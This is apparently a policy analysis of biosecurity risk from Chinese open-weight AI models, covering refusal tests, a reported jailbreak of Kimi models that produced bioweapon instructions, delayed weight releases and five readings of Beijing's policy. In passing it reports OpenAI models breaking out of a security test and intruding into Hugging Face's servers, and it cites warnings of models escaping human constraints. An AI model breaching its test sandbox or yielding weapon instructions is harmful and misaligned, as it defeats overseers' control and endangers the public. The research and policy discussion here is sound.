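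The comparison is somewhat uneven. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including any separate filters their developers run for dangerous subjects. It downloaded the weights of the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers, where only the refusals trained into the model were active. Z.AI's hosted service might well have done better. But anyone who downloads the weights gets the version CAISI tested, so this is the right comparison for questions of weight release. If anything, it understates the problem, because a malicious user would remove the trained refusals that CAISI left in place.

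In SaferAI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it received. This result was starker than CAISI's, probably because the questions were different. Honest scientists also need help with dual-use tasks, so some of GLM-5.2's answers may have been reasonable, but the model did not distinguish between acceptable and unacceptable requests within that set of tasks.

In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tried to measure two kinds of mistake, answering dangerous questions and refusing harmless ones. It tested 52 models released between 2022 and 2026 by ten major developers. The most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous questions, and the least cautious refused fewer than 10%. The best open-weight model refused fewer than half.

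That comparison is between open and closed models from all countries, so weak refusals are not unique to Chinese models. They may partly reflect a sensible choice by developers to spend less time on refusals that users can remove. But most people who download a model do not modify it, and trained refusals are the only protection they encounter unless the company hosting the model adds its own.

Models that normally refuse harmful requests can still answer them if a user works around their safeguards. In July 2026, Shanghai AI Laboratory's *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) reported that biological safeguards had failed in tests of 14 leading Chinese and American models, both open and closed. Two months later, researchers at the security company Mindgard got past the safeguards of two of Moonshot's Kimi models, according to *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons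 advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). Monitor's *Kitajska umetna inteligenca dala navodila za izdelavo biološkega orožja* (2026) reported that the models gave detailed instructions for making a biological weapon and that Moonshot opened an internal investigation. The instructions may have been wrong or incomplete, so the incident is better evidence about Kimi's safeguards than about its ability in biology.

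### Whether risk is rising

Single tests go out of date quickly. Since 2025, Concordia AI has tried to track how risks change over time with a monitoring platform that covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarises the platform's first report, which covered models from 15 leading developers worldwide and found that the biological risk index had risen by 38% in a year.

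The index combines a model's capabilities with the strength of its safeguards. It can rise because models become more capable, refuse less often, or both. If capability is causing the rise, better refusals will lower an open model's measured risk much more than its actual risk.

The platform's 2026 reports suggest that capability is the main cause. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving. In August, after launching a second version of the platform, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that increase may come from changes to the platform. Still, one would expect risk to rise despite better safeguards if models were learning dangerous skills faster than developers were containing them.

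### Real help to a beginner

None of these tests measured whether a beginner with a Chinese model could get further in a laboratory than one without it. Finding out would require a controlled trial on a harmless stand-in task, which takes laboratory space, volunteers and usually many weeks.

Release schedules leave little time for a proper trial. Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. A developer that wanted to run a trial would have to start with an earlier version of the model or delay the weights much longer than any Chinese company has yet announced.

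Chinese open models may therefore contain a lot of virology knowledge and refuse few questions, yet give beginners either little practical help or a considerable amount. Nobody has tested how much they help, so a developer that cites the lack of proof as a reason to publish has no test result to support that decision.

### What developers report when they release a model

At least seven Chinese developers now release capable models with open weights, according to *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of the national security risks. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the leading ones in September 2026.

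Chinese developers publish extensive results on coding and mathematics but little about misuse. CAISI noted that Z.AI reported no results on safeguards or hacking ability for GLM-5.2. The Next Web reported that Z.AI published no safety framework for that model. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax do not seem to have published biological tests with their main 2026 releases. They may run such tests privately, but outsiders cannot take unpublished tests into account.

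Anthropic, by contrast, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on long virology tasks and examined whether the model could help people with little expertise carry out the main steps of a biological attack, according to Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It ran the final tests on the version it released. The developer of an open model has an even stronger reason to test before release, since it cannot add safeguards afterward.

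DeepSeek has disclosed more in the past. It published a peer-reviewed paper on its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, which Tse and colleagues cite as an example of good documentation. They also warn, based on the R1 release, that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if someone gets past the model's safeguards. The paper came out eight months after the weights, so its reviewers could not have influenced the decision to release them.

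The British and American government institutes UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights became public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. It found K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. The institutes ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they ran no biology tests.

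### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 without publishing its weights. The company said it needed two more weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first, and wider access followed. Z.AI published the weights two weeks after the launch, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

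Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety publicly as its reason for delaying a weight release. If he is right, none had publicly delayed a release over biological risks by then either. Wagner took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open weights. His interpretation seems fair, although his organisation was working with Z.AI on the companion framework published three months later.

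The delay was useful, but not all the protections Z.AI described come with the weights. The published file includes the model's training to reject malicious tasks, but not the systems the company added to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

Z.AI delayed the model because its hacking skills had advanced faster than the company expected during the later stages of training, which it could notice only because it was measuring them. A company that does not test its models' biological capabilities will never get a similarly alarming result that gives it reason to delay a release. Hacking is also easier to measure than biological capability, because a computer can check within minutes whether an attack on a test system worked, while checking a biological procedure may take weeks in a laboratory.

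A short delay would also achieve less in biology than in cybersecurity. Security partners can use two weeks of early access to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers get the model, but health authorities cannot develop and distribute a vaccine in that time. If Model A's developer found that the model gave dangerous help with viruses, the developer would probably have to keep the weights private for much longer or train another version without the relevant knowledge.

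Moonshot's later efforts also concerned hacking. In October 2026, a month after the Mindgard findings, Concordia AI reported that the company was curbing the use of Kimi for cyberattacks.

### Filtered data and biological design models

Tse and colleagues recommend filtering dangerous material out of the training data and cite studies in which this did not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. But researchers do not yet know which documents give a model which abilities, so it is hard to decide what to remove.

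No major Chinese developer seems to have announced a model trained on data filtered to reduce biological risk. Filtering is a considerable commitment because a company must decide on it before the most expensive stage of training and cannot easily reverse it if customers complain. Z.AI has now endorsed the recommendation, so its next large model will be an early sign of how seriously it takes the advice.

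Biological design models get even less attention. Chinese groups publish the weights of models trained on biological data. ByteDance has released Protenix, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, and Alibaba researchers have released LucaOne, which was trained on DNA, RNA and protein sequences. Both are useful research tools, and publishing them is normal in the field.

Most of the tests described above would not work on such a model, because it cannot answer questions about laboratory technique and has no refusals to measure. Testers would instead need to find out whether it can predict or design dangerous changes to a virus, and that work is hazardous enough that few groups should do it.

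## Whether promotion and risk warnings are consistent

A government can consistently encourage open-weight models and warn about biological weapons if the models it encourages are not the ones it is worried about. The two positions conflict when a model like Model A, which is strong in virology, is about to become public. As far as outsiders can tell, the warnings have not yet stopped any release. Commentators offer roughly five explanations for this, which overlap but lead to different expectations about what officials would do if a dangerous model appeared.

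### Warnings for show

The most cynical explanation is that officials issue the warnings mainly to look responsible. China has listed weapons misuse as an AI risk since 2024 but still does not require developers to test for it. On this view, a government that took the risk seriously would eventually require someone to address it.

The best evidence for scepticism is the 2025 standard for generative AI services, which dropped its predecessor's only passage on biological weapons. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, warned that year of an "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety, citing as an example the safety pledge that DeepSeek, Alibaba and others signed in December 2024.

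The placement of the warnings suggests that they are sincere rather than intended to impress foreign audiences. They appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is mainly for readers in China. The Global AI Governance Action Plan and Xi's speech in Shanghai, which had the largest foreign audiences, do not mention biological weapons. Tsinghua's collection of essays on misuse by terrorists is weaker evidence of sincerity because it grew out of talks with foreign institutes.

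China's lack of a rule on published weights is also weak evidence that its officials are indifferent to weapons misuse. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the United States had no legal tool for controlling published weights in August 2026. Few people would conclude from this that American officials are indifferent to biological weapons.

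### A choice not yet made

Graham Webster of Stanford University thinks that Beijing has not decided whether to put development or security first. In Webster's account, Chinese leaders want both equally and know that the two can conflict. Open weights help with development and may threaten security, but nothing has yet forced the leaders to put one goal above the other.

Webster's best evidence that the two are consistent is Xi's July speech, which paired openness with security and closed by calling for better protection against loss of control, although many people took it as a commitment to open weights whatever the risk. Webster also traces the speech's wording on open source to the 2017 AI development plan, which predates large language models, so the wording was not coined for weight releases. The Interim Measures on generative AI also commit the state to equal emphasis on development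 and security.

Webster expects officials to restrict releases only when the risks they cannot reduce outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. He thinks that if someone showed a model could help create a new pathogen, this could "capture leaders' imaginations" and lead to new controls. But officials might decide it was enough to remove dangerous training data or train models to refuse dangerous requests, though refusals would do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models.

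Chinese legal scholars are still arguing about where to draw the line. At a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property tribunal in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would file basic open-source technology with the authorities. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology central to national security would mostly stay closed. Huang Li, another scholar, would go further and bar developers from publishing any weights that could help someone work out how to synthesise the components of biological or chemical weapons. This is the clearest Chinese proposal for withholding weights on biological grounds, and Huang had support from a major state research fund. Cheung and Wang report that by late July a commentary account of the state broadcaster was explaining the idea of tiers to the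 public, but they describe it as a conversation, not legislation. The October export draft covers some top models, but it includes neither Chen's security assessment nor Huang's biological test.

The same two aims appear in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the problems of governing AI globally, Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan wants governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment and to draw safety red lines, but does not specify any of those lines.

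According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post cautions that the essay does not call for slowing down, and that some people may read it as the journal's own view.

Webster's reading that China is undecided is hard to disprove, because a restriction on open weights next year would count as a decision and anything else as continued indecision. Meanwhile, companies keep publishing weights that nobody can recall. Webster himself has some doubts about asking why Beijing has not cracked down, because the question assumes there was good reason to expect a crackdown. He compares it to American scholars spending years asking when a richer China would become a democracy.

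### Waiting for a dangerous model

Perhaps officials have a risk threshold in mind and current models are below it. This policy would be sensible if today's models are not dangerous enough to justify giving up the benefits of openness, and if officials will identify any model that is that dangerous before its developer posts the weights.

China's lag behind the United States in AI supports the first and third of these. Lawfare reported in July 2026 that Britain's AI Security Institute had found leading open-weight models to be four to seven months behind the frontier. Several Chinese experts have told Webster that the Americans will probably meet any extraordinary danger first, which would give Beijing time to block the next Chinese release. An engineer at Zhipu (Z.AI) made a related argument to Cheung and Wang, that few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a scale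 that would threaten China, and that the United States has that power but already has better models. This argument is reasonable for Model B but not for the much smaller Model C.

Some outside researchers expect China to reach the threshold soon. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told the South China Morning Post that China "may make the same calculation as the US" and find some models too dangerous to release, especially in open form. He compared them to Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first offered only to selected organisations. Witzke is also one of the few who name biosecurity alongside hacking (Shen 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy*). Two weeks before the ministries published their export draft, Fedasiuk (2026) also predicted in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* that the most powerful Chinese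 models would not remain freely downloadable.

The assumption that officials will notice dangerous capabilities is weak. One contributor to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of scenarios from July 2026, writes that the government "does not seem to monitor model releases for cyber or bio capabilities". A six-month warning from America is of little use unless somebody in China then tests Chinese models for the same ability. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington research group CNAS, argues that without reliable tests, officials will misjudge some models, and any dangerous one they let through will spread worldwide. Its examples of harmful use are cyberattacks and biological design.

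The release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 also looks like a missed threshold. Zhou Li's *从技术变革到全球治理* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5 on a CyberGym test of reasoning about software flaws, the best result in the world and ahead of Mythos 5. Z.AI published the weights anyway, after a two-week delay that it presented as its own decision. One benchmark does not measure everything an attacker needs, but if the world's best score on a hacking test is not enough to trigger a limit, the threshold is very high or nobody has set one.

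### A phone call instead of a rule

Only a few Chinese companies can train a frontier model, and all of them need the government's goodwill. Officials may therefore see no need for a published rule, since they can privately ask a company not to release a model and expect it to comply. A private request is also easier to reverse than a rule, and does not embarrass a government that has just promised the world more open models.

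Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry consulted companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu before the October draft. ChinaTalk's contributors add that developers are in regular informal contact with regulators. A company with an alarming model would probably tell regulators and seek informal approval, for fear of a crackdown if it released the model too hastily.

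They considered three outcomes for a hypothetical Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos: an ordinary release, a staged release that starts with ministries and trusted companies, or lasting secrecy inside laboratories and government. They disagree about how likely lasting secrecy is, with estimates from 10% to 45%. They follow the same news and work together, so the spread is a fair indication of how little anyone outside those laboratories and the government can see.

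Informal control works only if officials know what to ask about, and most people with the expertise to brief them have a stake in the industry. It also depends on personal contact, and the regulator probably has none with a university group about to post a model like Model C.

The October draft also fits poorly with this reading, because the ministries would probably not have needed 23 AI entries and an interim duty to register if phone calls were enough. The formal rules may be meant for companies that want to leave, as Manus did, while cooperative companies still get a call. But outsiders can't tell whether an official privately approved a release or never heard about it.

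### Hackers and foreign buyers

The last explanation is that officials act on dangers that have already harmed China, such as hacking and the loss of technology, and worry only in principle about AI-assisted biological weapons, which have not harmed it.

Kendra Schaefer said on a Trivium China podcast in July that she thought the government was balancing the competitiveness of Chinese models, cybersecurity, and control over technology leaving the country, none of which concerns biological risk. According to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), officials also discussed making it an offence under the National Security Law to steal or leak proprietary model technology, and restricting funding for AI start-ups. The October draft followed the same priorities, with entries for malicious code and very large models but none for biological ability.

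Party publications have a similar gap. The dangers in Qing Yuan's essay include models escaping control, deepfakes, autonomous weapons and automated attacks on water and power networks, but the essay never mentions biological weapons. Its closest reference to biology is public health monitoring, which it lists among the uncontroversial subjects on which countries could start to cooperate. In July, after OpenAI models broke out of a security test and intruded into Hugging Face's servers, *Qiushi*'s website carried a commentary by Zhong Yan, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026). Zhong supports open source and wants companies to add guardrails, but also leaves out biology.

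In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, October 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was making clear that it could shut off the flow of open models, but was not doing so. She describes the stakes for the Chinese industry and for the start-ups and research institutions abroad that have come to depend on it, but not biological risks. A government that wants this kind of leverage has reason to control its most sought-after models, even if they contain little information about viruses.

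In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith finds that both China and the United States have largely ignored the biological risk from open models while competing for the lead in AI.

GLM-5.3 is a problem for this reading as well. If officials fear hacking most, it is odd that the weights of such a capable hacking model were released, and odder that the model, at 743 billion parameters by Zhou's count, is well below the draft's size limit. The draft fits a fear of losing technology better than a fear of hacking. It would also ban exports of pathogen technology outright, so officials do act on biosecurity when it concerns laboratories and organisms. The fifth reading would be more exact if it said that different officials handle biosecurity and AI, and that nobody is clearly responsible for a model that involves both.

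With that change, the fifth reading best explains what the rules cover, and Webster's reading, which is compatible with it, best explains why there are so few of them. The first reading is too cynical, given that officials wrote the documents largely for each other. The third depends on a monitoring system that no outsider has seen. The fourth could be true without leaving much evidence.

### An attempted attack abroad

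Suppose police in another country arrest a group that was trying to grow a dangerous pathogen, and on its computers they find a Chinese open-weight model whose refusals have been removed. What would China do about the next open-weight release?

The government would have a strong reason to react even if it cared little about biological misuse itself. Webster thinks a cyber catastrophe involving a Chinese model could provoke recriminations like those over Covid. If the catastrophe involved a pathogen, the press would widely make that comparison. Andrew Polk, who hosts the Trivium China podcast, expects that after a serious cyber incident people would assume the Party had caused it deliberately. Schaefer thinks such a shock could lead both China and the United States to require approval for any release.

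Some reaction is therefore likely on every reading, and the form it takes would be more informative than the fact that it happened.

| Reading | After an attempted attack abroad | After an alarming test a week before release |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings for show | Statements and a new voluntary pledge; releases continue | The company decides alone |
| No choice yet | A hurried pause, then a dispute over data filtering, delays or a ban | Depends on which agency hears first |
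| Waiting for danger | A quick binding rule on biological ability, whatever the model's size | Officials stop the release |
| Informal control | Several companies postpone releases, with no published order | A private refusal; the company gives another reason for the delay |
| Hacking and technology first | Tighter control of large models; no biological test | The release goes ahead, perhaps with better refusals |

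If the attackers had used an old model that provided no more information than a textbook, officials could fairly argue that the model had made no difference. That argument would be harder to make if investigators showed that the model had solved a problem the attackers could not solve alone.

### An alarming test a week before release

In the second case, Model A's developer runs a proper trial on a harmless stand-in task and finds that beginners with the model do far better than beginners without it. The launch is in seven days. There is no public outrage to force anyone to act, and the developer has no clear legal duty to report the result.

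If the third reading is right, officials would stop the release, because this would be the dangerous model they were waiting for. If the first or fifth is right, they would not intervene. A delay would count against the first and fifth readings only if officials had asked for it, since the company might hold back on its own to protect its reputation, as Z.AI did over hacking.

On the second reading, the process may be messier. Schaefer guessed in July that China would let companies offer a hosted model immediately but make them wait for a security assessment before publishing the weights. But she doubts that the commerce ministry knows enough about AI safety to run such a system. She recalls that when regulators had to approve exports of "safe" data without a definition of safe, they stopped approving anything because nobody wanted to be responsible for letting a major risk through. An official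 who received Model A's trial results with no biological standard to compare them with might do the same. The weights would then stay private for months, which would look like caution even though no one had decided that they were dangerous.

Suppose instead that a university group found that Model C had a serious ability to design dangerous changes to a virus. Informal control would probably fail because the government would lack contact with the group. A government with a real biological threshold would need a way to reach universities as well as the large companies.

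### Evidence that would tell the readings apart

The final export catalogue will be the first test of these readings. If it lists models with dangerous biological abilities, without automatic licensing, that would be hard to reconcile with the first or fifth reading. If the ministries keep the limits on size and ranking but add nothing on biology, the fifth becomes more likely. The others would still be possible, since officials could plan to deal with biology elsewhere.

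The third reading would become much more convincing if Chinese regulators began to measure models' biological ability before any incident and could name a result that would stop a release. Evidence for the fourth would include several companies postponing the release of their weights in the same few weeks with vague explanations, or a former employee describing the call. Repeated delays over hacking and none over biology would favour the fifth, but only if the companies had tested for both.

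Talks with the United States may also help. On 20 November 2026 President Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's own record of the meeting adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs. A joint statement that named biological misuse of open weights would be new, but as a diplomatic text it might not require any Chinese developer to change anything.

Webster's reading is the hardest to test, but it predicts that different parts of the government will keep sending different signals. It would be much less convincing if officials still made no choice after a serious biological incident, because the first reading would then explain their behaviour more simply.

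The strongest evidence would come from how officials treat a small model. They could restrict Model B because it is valuable, or Model A because of its abilities outside virology. But if they stopped a university from posting a 7-billion-parameter model trained on public viral genomes, the decision would be hard to explain by anything other than concern about biological misuse.
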